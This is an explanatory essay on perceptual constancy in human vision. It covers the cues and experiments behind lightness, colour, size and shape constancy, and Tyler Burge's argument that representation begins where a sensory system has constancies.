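# Perceptual constancy as the threshold of representation

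## Proximal stimulation, distal properties and what it takes to represent

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a property of something in the environment, such as its size, shape or colour, as the same while the stimulation of the sense organs changes greatly. A person walking away does not seem to shrink, although their image in an onlooker's eye gets smaller. Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposes that representation begins with constancy. On his proposal, a sensory system with constancies has states that are accurate or inaccurate about the world, while a system without them merely responds to it. If Burge is right, bacteria and thermostats represent nothing, and whether a spider or an artificial neural network represents its surroundings depends on whether it has constancies.

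### Being right or wrong about something

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, begin with John, who is searching the Arizona desert for a scorpion. He looks under a small rock, sees what looks like a scorpion and swings a net down on it. It is plastic, left there by a graduate student as a prank. John gives up, sits down on a larger rock, feels a sharp pain and realises that the real scorpion was there.

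John's visual experience was inaccurate, since there was no scorpion under the small rock. The pain was unpleasant, and John learned something from it, given what he already knew about scorpions. But it makes little sense to ask whether the pain was accurate, because no state of the world would make it accurate or inaccurate.

In the sense used here, a state represents something when it is about that thing and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Its accuracy conditions are the way the world must be for the state to be accurate. For John's experience, the condition is that there is a scorpion under the rock. A state misrepresents when the world does not meet its accuracy conditions, so misrepresentation is one kind of representation. John's experience could not have been wrong about a scorpion under the rock unless it was about one.

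Burge's own term is "veridicality conditions", which covers both the truth of beliefs and the accuracy of perceptions. In *Origins of Perception* (2010; translated into Portuguese by Barcellos, 2026), he reserves "true" and "false" for states structured like sentences, such as beliefs, and argues that perceptions lack that structure.

Both halves of the scorpion story need some qualification. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge contrasts beliefs, memories and perceptions with pains and tickles, but says only that pains and tickles are not accurate or inaccurate "in themselves". A pain usually seems to be somewhere in the body, and that apparent location can be wrong, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing foot. Burge allows for this in *Origins of Perception*. He denies that the painful quality is a perception, but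 grants that locating a pain often draws on proprioception, the sense of the body's own position, which does have constancies. Some philosophers go further and hold that pain itself represents damage to the body. That dispute is only about how the definitions apply to pain, so it doesn't undermine the definitions themselves.

John's eyesight may not have been at fault in the case of the plastic scorpion. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) takes it as beyond serious doubt that the visual system represents shape, texture, colour, lightness and motion. He thinks it is a hard empirical question, to be settled case by case, whether the visual system also represents kinds of thing or leaves them to memory and thought. John may have seen the toy's shape and colour correctly and only misclassified it. A mistake about size or distance is a clearer example of perceptual error.

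Burge also requires that being accurate or inaccurate be part of what makes a representational state the kind of state it is. Other users of the word "representation" often leave this restriction out, but without it, almost anything could count, since anyone can assign accuracy conditions to almost anything. In Burge's examples, one could call an organism's DNA a more or less accurate representation of its body, or treat a planet's position as a representation of its normal path around the sun. Genetics and astronomy don't need these descriptions. To judge whether a state meets the requirement, Burge looks at whether the science of such states needs accuracy to explain them.

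### Proximal stimulation and distal properties

Proximal stimulation is the energy that reaches the sense organs, such as the pattern of light on the retina or the vibration of air at the eardrum. For an artificial network, the counterpart is the array of pixel values it receives. A distal property is a property of something in the environment, such as the size of a tree or the shape of a plate. Perception starts from proximal stimulation and yields states about distal properties, so people see the tree and not the small, curved, upside-down image of it on their retinas.

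Distal properties can be relative to the viewer. In *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (2022), Tyler Burge and the vision scientist Johannes Burge count an object's distance from the viewer and its slant relative to the viewer as distal, along with its size and shape. All of these are facts about the scene. When a round dinner plate lies at a slant, its roundness and slant are both distal, while the ellipse it projects onto the retina is proximal.

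People can become aware of that ellipse, and painters train themselves to do so, but whether they perceive it is disputed. The psychologists Morales, Bax and Firestone argued in 2020 that perception represents such "perspectival" shapes. Their subjects had to pick out an ellipse facing them head-on, and took longer when the alternative was a circle rotated to project the same ellipse. Burge and Burge reply that subjects were also less accurate in that condition, and that because the two outlines matched, subjects had to rely on weaker cues such as shading and visible edges, which is enough to slow them down. On their account, viewers sense the ellipse on the retina but perceive only the plate, its shape and its slant.

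### The underdetermination problem

Size shows most simply why getting from the proximal to the distal is difficult. The size of an object's image on the retina depends on its visual angle, the angle between the lines that run from the eye to the object's two ends. For an object of size S at distance D, the formula, as *Visual Angle* gives it, is

θ = 2 arctan(S / 2D)

A person 1.8 m tall has a visual angle of about 10.3° at a distance of 10 m and about 5.2° at 20 m. A child 0.9 m tall at 10 m has exactly the same visual angle as the person at 20 m, because the angle depends only on the ratio of height to distance. Any other object with that ratio would have the same angle.

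| Object | Size (S) | Distance (D) | Visual angle (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, near | 1.8 m | 10 m | 10.3° |
| Adult, far | 1.8 m | 20 m | 5.2° |
| Child | 0.9 m | 10 m | 5.2° |
| Doll | 9 cm | 1 m | 5.2° |
| Statue | 9 m | 100 m | 5.2° |

Anyone who knows an object's size and distance can calculate its visual angle. Given only the angle, the formula S = 2D tan(θ/2) has two unknowns, size (S) and distance (D). An angle of 5.2° shows only that the object's size is about 0.09 times its distance. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon, as CUNY's *Size/Distance Relationships* points out, yet the two cast images of similar size on the retina.

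This is a case of the underdetermination problem, in which the same proximal stimulation could have come from many different distal scenes. Burge calls it the central problem of the psychology of perception. It also arises for properties other than size. A three-dimensional scene projects onto a surface in just one way, but a flat image is compatible with indefinitely many three-dimensional scenes, so no calculation from the image alone can identify the real one.

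People judge size using cues to distance as well as visual angle. One such cue is binocular disparity, the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. These cues help greatly in practice, but they are also proximal, and other scenes could have produced them. A 3D film, for example, gives the two eyes the disparities that a deep scene would, even though the screen is flat. In *Origins of Perception*, Burge therefore applies the problem to everything the visual system receives, not just the retinal image.

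The stimulation also leaves open which percept will follow. A visual system could in principle respond to a 5.2° image with a percept of a small figure nearby or a tall one further off. Vision scientists try to discover why one percept results and not another, and Burge calls the law-like patterns they find "formation principles". These patterns favour some possible causes over others, generally those common in the perceiver's normal environment. When an unusual scene produces the same stimulation as a common one, the result is an illusion. A perceptual system that forms definite percepts from ambiguous stimulation will sometimes make such errors, even when nothing is wrong with the eyes or the brain.

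### Constancy and sensory registration

Human vision copes with the problem well enough that people seldom notice it. When an adult walks from 10 m to 20 m away, their visual angle halves, but they still look the same height. Cohen gives other everyday examples in *Perceptual Constancy*. A plain coffee cup looks uniform in colour although its shaded side sends less light to the eye, a penny looks round from an angle, and a speaker's voice seems equally loud from across the room and from a metre away.

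Cohen shows that the common textbook definition of constancy, a stable perceptual response under changing conditions, cannot be quite right. Anyone looking at a partly shaded cup can see where the shadow falls, so the responses to its two sides must differ. People can likewise tell a distant telephone pole from a near one by how it looks, even though the two look the same size. Cohen concludes that perception picks up both a similarity and a difference, and that nobody has yet given a general account of which similarities amount to constancy.

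Burge defines a perceptual constancy as a capacity to represent a distal property, or a particular object, as the same across large changes in proximal stimulation. The percepts may differ, since each presents the property from its own perspective, as long as they all represent the same property. Burge offers constancy as the feature that distinguishes sensory systems that represent from those that do not. He does not try to define representation by means of constancy, which would be circular because his definition of constancy already uses the word "represent".

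Burge calls what the other systems do sensory registration. In *Reply to Block* he says that features of the environment cause registrational states, and that these states correlate with those features and have the function of doing so, but do not have accuracy conditions as part of their nature. The earliest stages of human vision, which encode the light on the retina, are registrational. Burge thinks the taste of salt is too, because the tongue's response follows the saltiness of the food so directly that there is no need to suppose a capacity for identifying one property from several perspectives.

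The people in the table illustrate the difference. A detector that responded only to visual angle would treat the far adult and the child alike and the two adults differently. A visual system with size constancy would group the two adults together and the child separately. The detector might be very reliable, and very useful to an animal that had to dodge looming objects, but it would not represent how tall anything is.

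That illustration slightly oversimplifies, because a registrational state can also correlate with something distal, as the taste of salt does. Ignoring some variation in its input isn't enough to make a system representational either. Burge points out that every sensory system filters out noise and tolerates some change in the conditions of stimulation, and he denies that this tolerance is in itself perceptual constancy. He declines to give a general formula for distinguishing the two.

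### Two answers to where representation begins

One long-standing answer is that representation begins wherever a state has the function of carrying information. Correlation alone is not enough, because it leaves no room for error. Adams and Maher illustrate this with the fossil thigh bone of a Megalosaurus, unearthed at Cornwell in England in 1676. The fossil carries information about the size of the original bone, because the bone's size caused the fossil's. It cannot carry misinformation. A palaeontologist may mistake some of the surrounding rock for bone, but that error is the palaeontologist's, not the fossil's. Teleosemantic theories, such as those of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, allow for error by appealing to biological function. Roughly, a state that is supposed to indicate a predator misrepresents when it occurs and there is no predator.

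This answer is attractive because it uses only notions that biology already has and allows for a gradual passage from the light-sensitivity of an amoeba to human sight. It also implies that a great many things represent. Burge's examples in *Origins of Perception* include plants sensitive to light, paramecia sensitive to chemicals and water pumps sensitive to the level of a liquid. He calls theories of this kind deflationary. He does not object to using the word "representation" so broadly, but he argues that it then adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions correlation, causes and functions. If he is wrong, there is much less reason to set a higher threshold for representation.

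The other answer sets a higher threshold, and those who give it disagree about how high. Several twentieth-century philosophers, including P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, tied the representation of objects to language or to general concepts, which would exclude most animals and all young infants. Burge's threshold is much lower, because constancies require neither concepts nor beliefs. He finds them in bees and spiders, and in *Perception* (2014) he names certain arthropods, the group that includes both, as the simplest animals known to have them.

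## How human vision achieves constancy of lightness, colour, size and shape

Of the visual constancies, psychologists have studied those of lightness, colour, size and shape most closely. Each involves a version of the underdetermination problem, because the light that reaches the eye depends both on a distal property, such as the reflectance of a sheet of paper, and on something else, such as the strength of the lighting. Experiments have identified many of the cues that the visual system uses to separate the two contributions, and have shown what happens when those cues are missing or misleading, and that the separation is usually incomplete.

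### Lightness

The reflectance of a surface is the share of incoming light that it sends back, and its lightness is the shade it appears to have on the scale from black to white. The eye receives only luminance, the amount of light coming from the surface. For a matte surface,

luminance = reflectance × illumination / π

with illumination in lux and luminance in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). White paper has a reflectance of about 0.9, so in a dim room at 100 lux its luminance is about 29 cd/m². Black paper has a reflectance of about 0.05, so outdoors at 10,000 lux its luminance is about 159 cd/m². The black paper sends the eye more than five times as much light as the white paper does, yet each looks its own shade.

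Soranzo and Gilchrist (2019), in *Layer and framework theories of lightness*, trace the modern debate about lightness constancy to two nineteenth-century physiologists. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the visual system unconsciously estimates the illumination and allows for it. Ewald Hering thought that simpler processes were enough, such as adaptation, changes in pupil size and lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells suppress one another's activity.

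David Katz made the first systematic measurements of lightness constancy early in the twentieth century. His subjects adjusted a grey disc in bright light until it looked the same shade as a disc in shadow. Their matches fell between equal luminance, which would have meant no constancy, and equal reflectance, which would have meant perfect constancy. The matches were closer to equal reflectance, but the shadowed disc still looked somewhat darker than an identical disc in the light.

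Psychologists express such results with a constancy index, often called the Brunswik ratio after the psychologist Egon Brunswik:

constancy index = (match − proximal value) / (distal value − proximal value)

The proximal value is the setting that would match the stimulation alone, and the distal value is the setting that would match the property itself. Suppose the shadowed disc has a reflectance of 0.40 and receives a quarter as much light as the other disc. The brightly lit disc would then match the shadowed disc's luminance at a reflectance of 0.10 and its true shade at 0.40. A subject who chooses 0.30 scores (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.67, or 67%. A score above 1 means that the subject overcompensated. Percentages from different studies are not always comparable, because the score depends on the scale. The psychologist Robert Thouless used logarithms of the three values, which would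 give the same match a score of 79%.

In 1948, Hans Wallach showed subjects discs of light, each surrounded by a ring of a different luminance, and had them adjust one disc to match another. Two discs looked equally light when the ratio of disc luminance to ring luminance was the same. A disc of 50 cd/m² inside a ring of 100, for example, would match a disc of 10 inside a ring of 20. This rule helps with constancy because the same illumination normally falls on a surface and its immediate surroundings. The illumination scales both luminances equally, so it cancels out of their ratio and leaves the ratio of the two reflectances. The rule also leads to an illusion called simultaneous contrast, in which the same grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one.

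Ratios between neighbours do not directly relate surfaces that are far apart. Edwin Land and John McCann addressed this in 1971 with a model called retinex. McCann Imaging's *Retinex* describes how the model takes the ratio of light at closely spaced points and multiplies these ratios in sequence across the image. The model also ignores small, gradual changes, on the assumption that illumination varies smoothly while reflectance changes abruptly where one material meets another.

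Three sheets of paper in a row might have reflectances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, under light that strengthens smoothly from 100 lux at the far left to 400 lux at the far right. The luminance is about 25 cd/m² at the left end of the row and 51 at the right end, although the right-hand sheet is less reflective. At each edge between sheets, the illumination is practically the same on both sides, so the luminance falls to a quarter at the first edge and doubles at the second. Multiplying ¼ by 2 gives ½, the true ratio of the third sheet's reflectance to the first's. Retinex fails where illumination changes sharply, as at the corner of a building with one sunlit wall and one shaded wall, because it treats the change in light as a change in reflectance.

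Human vision also uses the form of edges, as a well-known figure by the vision scientist Edward Adelson (1995) shows. It depicts a checkerboard with a shadow falling across it. A dark square in the light and a light square in the shadow are exactly the same shade of grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. Viewers misjudge the printed shades while correctly seeing which square of the depicted board is lighter. According to the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, the shadowed square looks lighter by contrast with its darker neighbours, the shadow's blurred boundary indicates a change of lighting, and the X-shaped junctions where four squares meet usually indicate changes in paint.

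Perceived depth also affects lightness. In 1977 the psychologist Alan Gilchrist had people look through a peephole into a dim room with an opening onto a brightly lit one. By cutting notches in the papers on display, he changed which ones seemed to overlap, so that the same target appeared to be in either room. It looked nearly white when it seemed to be in the dim room and nearly black when it seemed to be in the bright one, although its luminance was the same and the image as a whole had hardly changed. Luminance ratios between neighbouring areas of the flat image cannot explain this difference. Subjects seem to have compared the target with the surfaces that appeared to lie in the same plane and so to share its illumination.

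Gilchrist and colleagues later reported a similarly large change when they made a distant boundary look like the edge of a shadow instead of an edge of paint, but that result is less secure. *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms* describes a challenge from Barbara Blakeslee and colleagues, who had observers judge lightness and brightness (apparent luminance) separately. The two judgements agreed when the lighting looked uniform but differed when an edge of illumination was clearly visible. Gilchrist's experiments may therefore have compared two different kinds of judgement.

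### Anchoring, and the dispute over lightness

Even a complete set of correct ratios leaves the actual shades open. A surface with four times the reflectance of its neighbour could be near-white beside mid-grey, or mid-grey beside black. Gilchrist's anchoring theory fills the gap with a rule: the highest luminance in a group of surfaces that share the same illumination looks white, and the visual system scales the rest from it. Soranzo and Gilchrist give the formula as

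perceived reflectance = (target luminance / highest luminance) × 90%

A white sheet beside the black paper outdoors would have a luminance of about 2,865 cd/m². The formula then gives the black paper a reflectance of 159 / 2,865 × 90%, or 5%. The white paper indoors is the brightest surface in its room, so the formula gives it 90%. Both values are correct. The visual system has to identify which surfaces share the same illumination, but it does not have to estimate how strong that illumination is.

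The anchoring rule also predicts errors. When Li and Gilchrist had people put their heads inside a dome painted half black and half grey, the black half looked grey and the grey half looked white. Adhémar Gelb reported a related illusion in 1929, which appears when a single piece of charcoal-coloured paper hangs in a spotlight. According to *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation*, the paper looks white on its own, darkens when a mid-grey paper is added to the beam, and darkens again when a white one is added. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, treat the anchoring rule as an example of what Burge calls a formation principle.

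To account for incomplete constancy, the theory adds that each surface's lightness is a weighted average of two values, one from comparison with surfaces under the same illumination and the other from comparison with the whole visual field. If someone could see the indoor paper and the sunlit sheet together, the indoor paper would be white by the local comparison and almost black by the global one, and should look slightly grey. The local value gets more weight when the region contains more distinct patches. Katz, and later Burzlaff, found poor constancy when subjects compared single discs in light and shadow, but almost perfect constancy when each region held 48 patches.

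At least one prediction of the averaging account has failed. When a spotlight falls on a row of five squares running from black to white, the black one looks light grey and the range appears compressed. The original theory implied that this compression would stop increasing once the spotlight was 30 times as strong as the room lighting, but Gilchrist and Ivory found that it kept increasing.

The main rivals to anchoring theory are layer theories, which hold that the visual system splits the image into a map of reflectance and an overlying map of illumination. They easily explain why people can see surface shades through haze or a reflection in a window, which anchoring theory cannot. They do not explain why extra patches improve constancy, or why the range of shades seen in the spotlit squares is compressed instead of every square looking lighter by the same amount. Soranzo and Gilchrist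 want a theory that combines both approaches but see no clear way to build one. Gilchrist helped to develop theories of both kinds, so his admission that neither is adequate carries some weight. Murray's (2021) review of two decades of research discusses several other families of models, including Bayesian models, which treat perception as statistical inference.

More recent work has revived the idea that perceiving lightness requires no estimate of lighting or depth. In *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained neural networks to rebuild natural images from their edges alone. The networks reproduced a wide range of human lightness illusions, including some that researchers had attributed to inferences about light sources and three-dimensional scenes. This shows that filling in surfaces from edges is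 enough to produce those errors, but not that human vision produces them this way. Gilchrist's peephole experiment is still difficult for any such account to explain, because it changed the target's perceived lightness while leaving the edges in the image almost unchanged.

### Colour

For colour constancy, the visual system must cope with changes in the spectrum of the light as well as its amount. Most people have three types of cone, the receptors used for colour vision, which respond best to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. A yellowish lamp raises the L signal from every surface relative to the S signal, yet a blue shirt still looks blue under it.

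Johannes von Kries, a student of Helmholtz, proposed that the visual system rescales each type of cone signal separately. In a common modern version, it divides each signal by the signal that a white surface would give under the same light:

L′ = L / L_white, M′ = M / M_white, S′ = S / S_white

Suppose in daylight a white sheet gives L and S signals of 100 each, and a shirt gives 50 and 80. Dividing the shirt's signals by the sheet's gives 0.5 and 0.8. A lamp that raises all L signals by a fifth and halves all S signals changes the sheet's signals to 120 and 50, and the shirt's to 60 and 40. Dividing again still gives 0.5 and 0.8. Receptors that become less sensitive under prolonged stimulation can do part of this rescaling without any explicit estimate of the lamp's colour.

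The method needs a good substitute for the white sheet. If the visual system used the average of the scene, it would treat a green forest under white light much like a grey scene under green light. Scaling is also only approximate, because some pairs of surfaces, called metamers, match under one light and differ under another. The three cone signals therefore cannot always determine how a surface will look when the light changes.

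David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed in 1994 that comparing surfaces can avoid the need to find a white standard. The ratio of the signals that two surfaces produce in one type of cone stays nearly constant when the illumination changes. In the example, the S signal from the shirt is 0.8 times the S signal from the sheet under both lights. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* explains that an observer could therefore treat a change in the ratio as a likely sign that one of the surfaces has changed, rather than the lighting. Stable ratios preserve the relations between colours, but they do not by themselves determine how any one surface looks.

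Researchers disagree about whether cone ratios explain what people see. *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias* tested 40 coloured illuminations and found the ratios almost constant. Yet when observers adjusted a patch until it looked grey, their settings were closer to the light a grey surface would have reflected than to what the ratios predicted. The ratios are also less reliable outdoors than simple examples suggest. Foster and Reeves (2022), in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments*, simulated changes of daylight over 50 natural scenes. They estimated that, even for an observer fully adapted to the light, colour appearance would change noticeably across at least 5% of the surface area in 60% of the scenes. Noticeable changes in the ratios would be somewhat more common. Strongly coloured surfaces were the most affected.

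Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, cite measurements of colour constancy ranging from 15% to 80% and argue that much of the variation comes from the task. In a typical laboratory experiment, subjects look at flat patches on a screen under two simulated lights at once, so their eyes cannot adapt fully to either.

Their own experiment was closer to ordinary life. Sixteen people each brought in something whose colour they knew well, such as a scarf or a book, and one brought two. The experimenters then took the objects away. Over several weeks, each subject came to an office where the daylight was either neutral or tinted by one of four filters on the window, and picked the best match from memory among 1,600 colour chips. In half the cases subjects picked the same chip under tinted light as under neutral light, and in 90% they picked either that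 chip or an immediate neighbour. The mean constancy index was 93.9%.

| Viewing conditions | Constancy index |
|---|---|
| Patches under two lights side by side, often on small screens | 13–50% |
| One light throughout, with the number of cues varied | 20–80% |
| Office lit through tinted windows, matching from memory | 93.9% (mean) |

Part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate the index. Gegenfurtner and colleagues used the Brunswik ratio, which counts only the part of an error that lies along the colour shift caused by the lighting, while another common index counts errors in every direction. When they simulated an observer with perfect colour constancy but realistic lapses of memory, the observer scored close to 100% on the Brunswik ratio but only about 80% on the other index. Some earlier reports of 80% may therefore have understated constancy. The Brunswik ratio can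 overstate it, because the ratio can be high even when a match is far off in another direction.

Measured constancy also depends on how subjects understand the task. Cohen describes an experiment by Arend and Reeves in which people compared two patches under different lights and were asked to match either their hue and saturation or the paper they seemed to be cut from. The same people showed low constancy under the first instruction and high constancy under the second. Matching a remembered scarf resembles matching the paper, so the 93.9% figure probably measures how well people identify surface colours more than whether the surfaces look the same under every light.

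### Size

On the traditional account of size constancy, the visual system does something equivalent to calculating an object's size as S = 2D tan(θ/2), where θ is the object's visual angle and D is the system's own estimate of its distance. A person 1.8 m tall standing 20 m away should look 1.8 m tall to a viewer who registers the distance correctly, but about 1.35 m tall to one who registers it as 15 m.

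Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring tested the role of distance cues in 1941. Their observer sat where two corridors met. In one corridor, the experimenters placed a disc of light at distances from about 3 m to 37 m, enlarging it with distance so that its visual angle was always one degree. The other corridor held a second disc about 3 m away, and the observer adjusted its size to match the first. An observer who matched visual angle would have set the second disc to about 5 cm every time, whereas one with perfect constancy would have matched the first disc's actual size, which ranged from about 5 cm to about 64 cm.

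Observers matched the size of the same discs under four viewing conditions, which differed only in the evidence about how far away the discs were. With both eyes open, they set the adjustable disc slightly larger than perfect constancy required. With one eye covered, their matches were close to perfect. When they looked through a tiny hole, their settings fell well short of constancy, and when black cloth also hid most of the reflections from the walls and floor, the settings came near to matching visual angle.

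Afterimages also show that apparent size depends on distance, because they look larger on a more distant surface even though their size on the retina is fixed. Someone who stares at a bright light and then looks at a wall sees an afterimage that seems to lie on the wall, and it looks about twice as large if the wall is twice as far away. This is Emmert's law, named after the ophthalmologist Emil Emmert, who described it in 1881. *Neural Correlates underlying Size Constancy in Virtual Three-Dimensional Space* reports that when Sperandio and colleagues repeated the demonstration in a brain scanner, activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) changed with the apparent size of the afterimage.

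That was surprising, because V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and textbooks describe it as a map of the retina. Scott Murray, Huseyin Boyaci and Daniel Kersten had found a similar effect in 2006 with a picture of a corridor containing two spheres of the same visual angle. The sphere that seemed further away looked larger and activated a larger area of V1. According to *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, both differences were about 20%. The scans do not show that V1 computes size itself. Qian and Yazdanbakhsh (2015), in *A Neural Model of Distance-Dependent Percept of Object Size Constancy*, suggest that other brain areas send information about distance back to V1, but describe the mechanism as unknown.

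It is also unclear how far these effects explain size constancy in ordinary scenes. *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* puts size constancy in pictures at only 10–45% of that in the real world, where viewers also have binocular disparity, changes in view as they move, and vergence (the inward turning of the eyes towards a near object).

*Minimal theory of 3D vision* raises a more basic objection, to the common practice of treating Emmert's law as an instance of size constancy. The law concerns the physical size people attribute to something, given its distance and visual angle. Size constancy, on this view, would require distant things to seem to take up more of the visual field than they do. A 20% increase of that kind is much smaller than the difference in physical size the corridor picture suggests, so the V1 results may apply to only part of what psychologists have called size constancy.

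### Shape

Slant complicates the perception of shape. As a round plate tilts away, its image narrows in proportion to the cosine of the slant, so at 60° the image is half as wide as it is long. A visual system can recover the real proportions by estimating the slant and dividing the image's ratio of width to length by the cosine, which gives 0.5 / cos 60° = 1, a circle. Cues to slant include binocular disparity, shading and the way surface texture becomes finer and more compressed with distance.

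An error in the estimated slant causes an error in the perceived shape. If the visual system takes the 60° slant to be 50°, the calculation gives 0.5 / cos 50°, or about 0.78, and the plate should look slightly elliptical. The constancy index is then (0.78 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 56%.

Thouless found this kind of compromise in 1931. He showed people discs lying at a slant and asked them to pick out or draw the shape they saw. They chose or drew ellipses rounder than the ones the discs projected to the eye. He called the effect "phenomenal regression to the real object", because the apparent shape had moved from the projected shape towards the true one without reaching it. He found intermediate matches for size and lightness too.

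Underestimated slant would explain the shortfall, but the evidence that perceived shape depends on perceived slant in this simple way is mixed. When people have judged both in experiments, their errors about slant have not always matched their errors about shape as the cosine rule predicts. People may judge some shapes more directly from other image features, such as symmetry, or may lack conscious access to the slant estimate their visual system uses.

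Instructions affect these matches, as they do colour matches. Cohen's *Computation and the Ambiguity of Perception* gives the example of a tilted dinner plate, which people can sort with either circles or ellipses seen face-on, depending on the instructions. An intermediate match may therefore be a compromise between two things the subject can see, and not only a failure to work out the true shape.

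All four constancies are nevertheless incomplete, even in studies designed to favour the distal property. Daoust (2017), in *Seeing Things As We Do*, reviews the measurements that Brunswik, Thouless and the psychologist Alberta Gilinsky began, and concludes that people rarely see the world with full constancy. She adds that partial constancy is often enough for effective action. Someone reaching for a plate, for example, does not need to see it as perfectly round.

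## Burge's argument that representation begins with perceptual constancy

Burge makes his case at length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and condenses it in *Origins of Perception*, a lecture from the same year. The argument turns on what scientists have to mention when they explain different kinds of sensory state, and it has five steps:

1. A state represents, in the sense that marks out a psychological kind, only if its accuracy conditions do some work in a successful explanation.
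2. Scientists can explain sensory registration without mentioning accuracy.
3. Perceptual psychologists explain how formation principles lead from ambiguous stimulation to a percept of one distal cause, and they have to mention accuracy and error to do so.
4. The sensory systems that need this kind of explanation are the ones with perceptual constancies.
5. Constancies therefore mark the point at which representation begins.

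### When accuracy explains something

The metal strip in a simple thermostat bends as it warms, even if the heat comes from a match held under it. Saying that the strip then misrepresents the temperature of the room would not help to explain why it bent.

Gilchrist's peephole experiment, in which the same target could look nearly white or nearly black, needs a different kind of explanation. It has to explain why people saw the target as white, and seeing a surface as white is already a state that can be right or wrong. Burge thinks explanations throughout vision science are of this kind. He takes the field's main task to be explaining how people perceive their surroundings correctly and when they experience illusions.

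Burge combines this with the view that science is the best guide to what kinds of thing exist. He considers the study of vision to have been a mature and mathematically rigorous science since the 1970s. If explaining vision requires states with accuracy conditions, that is a strong reason to believe in them. Instrumentalists, among whom Burge counts Daniel Dennett, hold that to call a state representational is to take a useful stance towards it. Burge replies that psychologists use representation in law-like generalisations, and that scientists normally take the kinds in their laws to be real.

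### Sensing without representing

According to Burge, explanations of sensory registration draw on the proximal stimulation, the rules by which an organism weights and combines signals from its sensors, the correlations between those signals and the environment, and the biological uses of those correlations. His simplest example is beaconing, in which an organism steers towards or away from the source of a light, sound or chemical. An organism steering towards a light turns right if the light falls more strongly on its right side than its left, and it keeps correcting its course as it moves. Bacteria and paramecia do this. Salmon beacon in a more elaborate way when they cross thousands of miles of ocean and follow a series of smells back to their spawning grounds. Burge argues that even this behaviour depends only on how strong the stimulation is, where on the body it falls and what traces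 earlier stimulation has left, so we can explain it without appealing to a state that is right or wrong about where the source is.

Path integration is a harder case. Some animals can wander away from home along a winding route and return in nearly a straight line, because they keep a running total of their movements:

x = Σ dᵢ cos φᵢ, y = Σ dᵢ sin φᵢ

Here dᵢ is the length of each leg of the journey and φᵢ its direction, measured anticlockwise from east. An animal that goes 30 m east and then 40 m north has x = 30 and y = 40, so home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m to the south-west. The total can be computed from signals as basic as the energy the animal uses in each step and the stress on its joints as it turns. Burge accepts that the total correlates with distance and direction and that it evolved because it helps animals find their way. He argues that it does not represent space unless perception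 supplies some of the input, because arithmetic on registered signals cannot give them a spatial significance they lacked.

That reason is weaker than it looks. Burge holds that the encoding of light on the retina does not represent anything either, yet the visual system processes it into percepts of objects in space. He therefore cannot mean that processing never turns registration into representation. He has to show that the visual system processes its input in a different way, and he uses objectification to make this distinction.

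### Formation principles and objectification

Burge insists that a visual system operates according to its formation principles, the patterns that lead from stimulation to a percept, without representing them. He compares it to the solar system, which moves according to physical laws without representing them. Unlike the solar system, the visual system has representational states, but none of them represents a formation principle. Many animals that perceive could not represent the mathematics involved, or represent their own percepts as percepts.

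When psychologists describe size constancy as equivalent to calculating S = 2D tan(θ/2), they need only suppose that percepts of size depend on visual angle and registered distance in roughly the way the formula describes, not that any state in the viewer's head stands for the formula. Burge still regards this processing as literally computational, but he rejects the common view that the computation works on meaningless symbols, in the way a program can sort words without regard to what they mean. If it did, psychologists could perhaps state all the laws of vision in terms of the symbols, without needing accuracy conditions. Burge finds no such layer of symbols in vision science.

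Burge calls the separation of what belongs to the environment from what is local to the perceiver's sensory surfaces "objectification". Someone who walks round a table with a plate on it receives a series of changing ellipses. The visual system responds to some of this variation as a sign of a changing viewpoint, and to the rest as a sign of a round plate. The viewer doesn't need any idea of the difference between appearance and reality. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, explains that the system must discriminate a shape from other shapes and from other features that matter to the animal's life, but not from illusions or philosophers' contrived alternatives.

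Perceptual systems achieve objectification through constancies. Constancies also introduce a distinction between what a state represents and how it represents it. Coliva notes that Burge compares them to the "informative identities" of the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star is the evening star" can tell someone something new because the two names present the same planet, Venus, in different ways. Similarly, seeing the plate from above and from the side produces different percepts of the same shape.

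This suggests why an explanation of constancy should mention accuracy. The many ellipses have little in common except that a round plate produced them, so a psychologist who leaves out roundness will find it hard to explain why the visual system groups them. An elliptical plate at the right slant can produce one of the same images, and the viewer may then see it as round. The same formation principles explain both the accurate percept and the mistaken one, which differ in whether the plate has the shape that the percept attributes to it.

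Burge makes the more cautious claim that constancies invite explanation in terms of accuracy because each is specific to a particular property. Lightness constancy compensates for changes in illumination, and shape constancy for changes in slant. The tolerance of a non-perceptual sense tends to be more general. Habituation, for example, weakens an organism's response to many kinds of repeated stimulus, whatever their source. These are only typical differences, so there may be borderline cases.

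### How strong the claim is

Burge holds that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has perceptual constancies. In *Origins of Objectivity* he says that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary, although Coliva quotes a phrase from the book in which he simply calls them "necessary and sufficient".

Burge is more exact in *Origins of Perception*, where he describes the claim of sufficiency as trivial. A perceptual constancy is by definition a capacity to represent something as the same, so any system that has one represents. Biologists therefore cannot use sufficiency as a quick test for perception. If an animal responds the same way to an object in changing light, they still have to find out whether it has a perceptual constancy or some simpler kind of tolerance.

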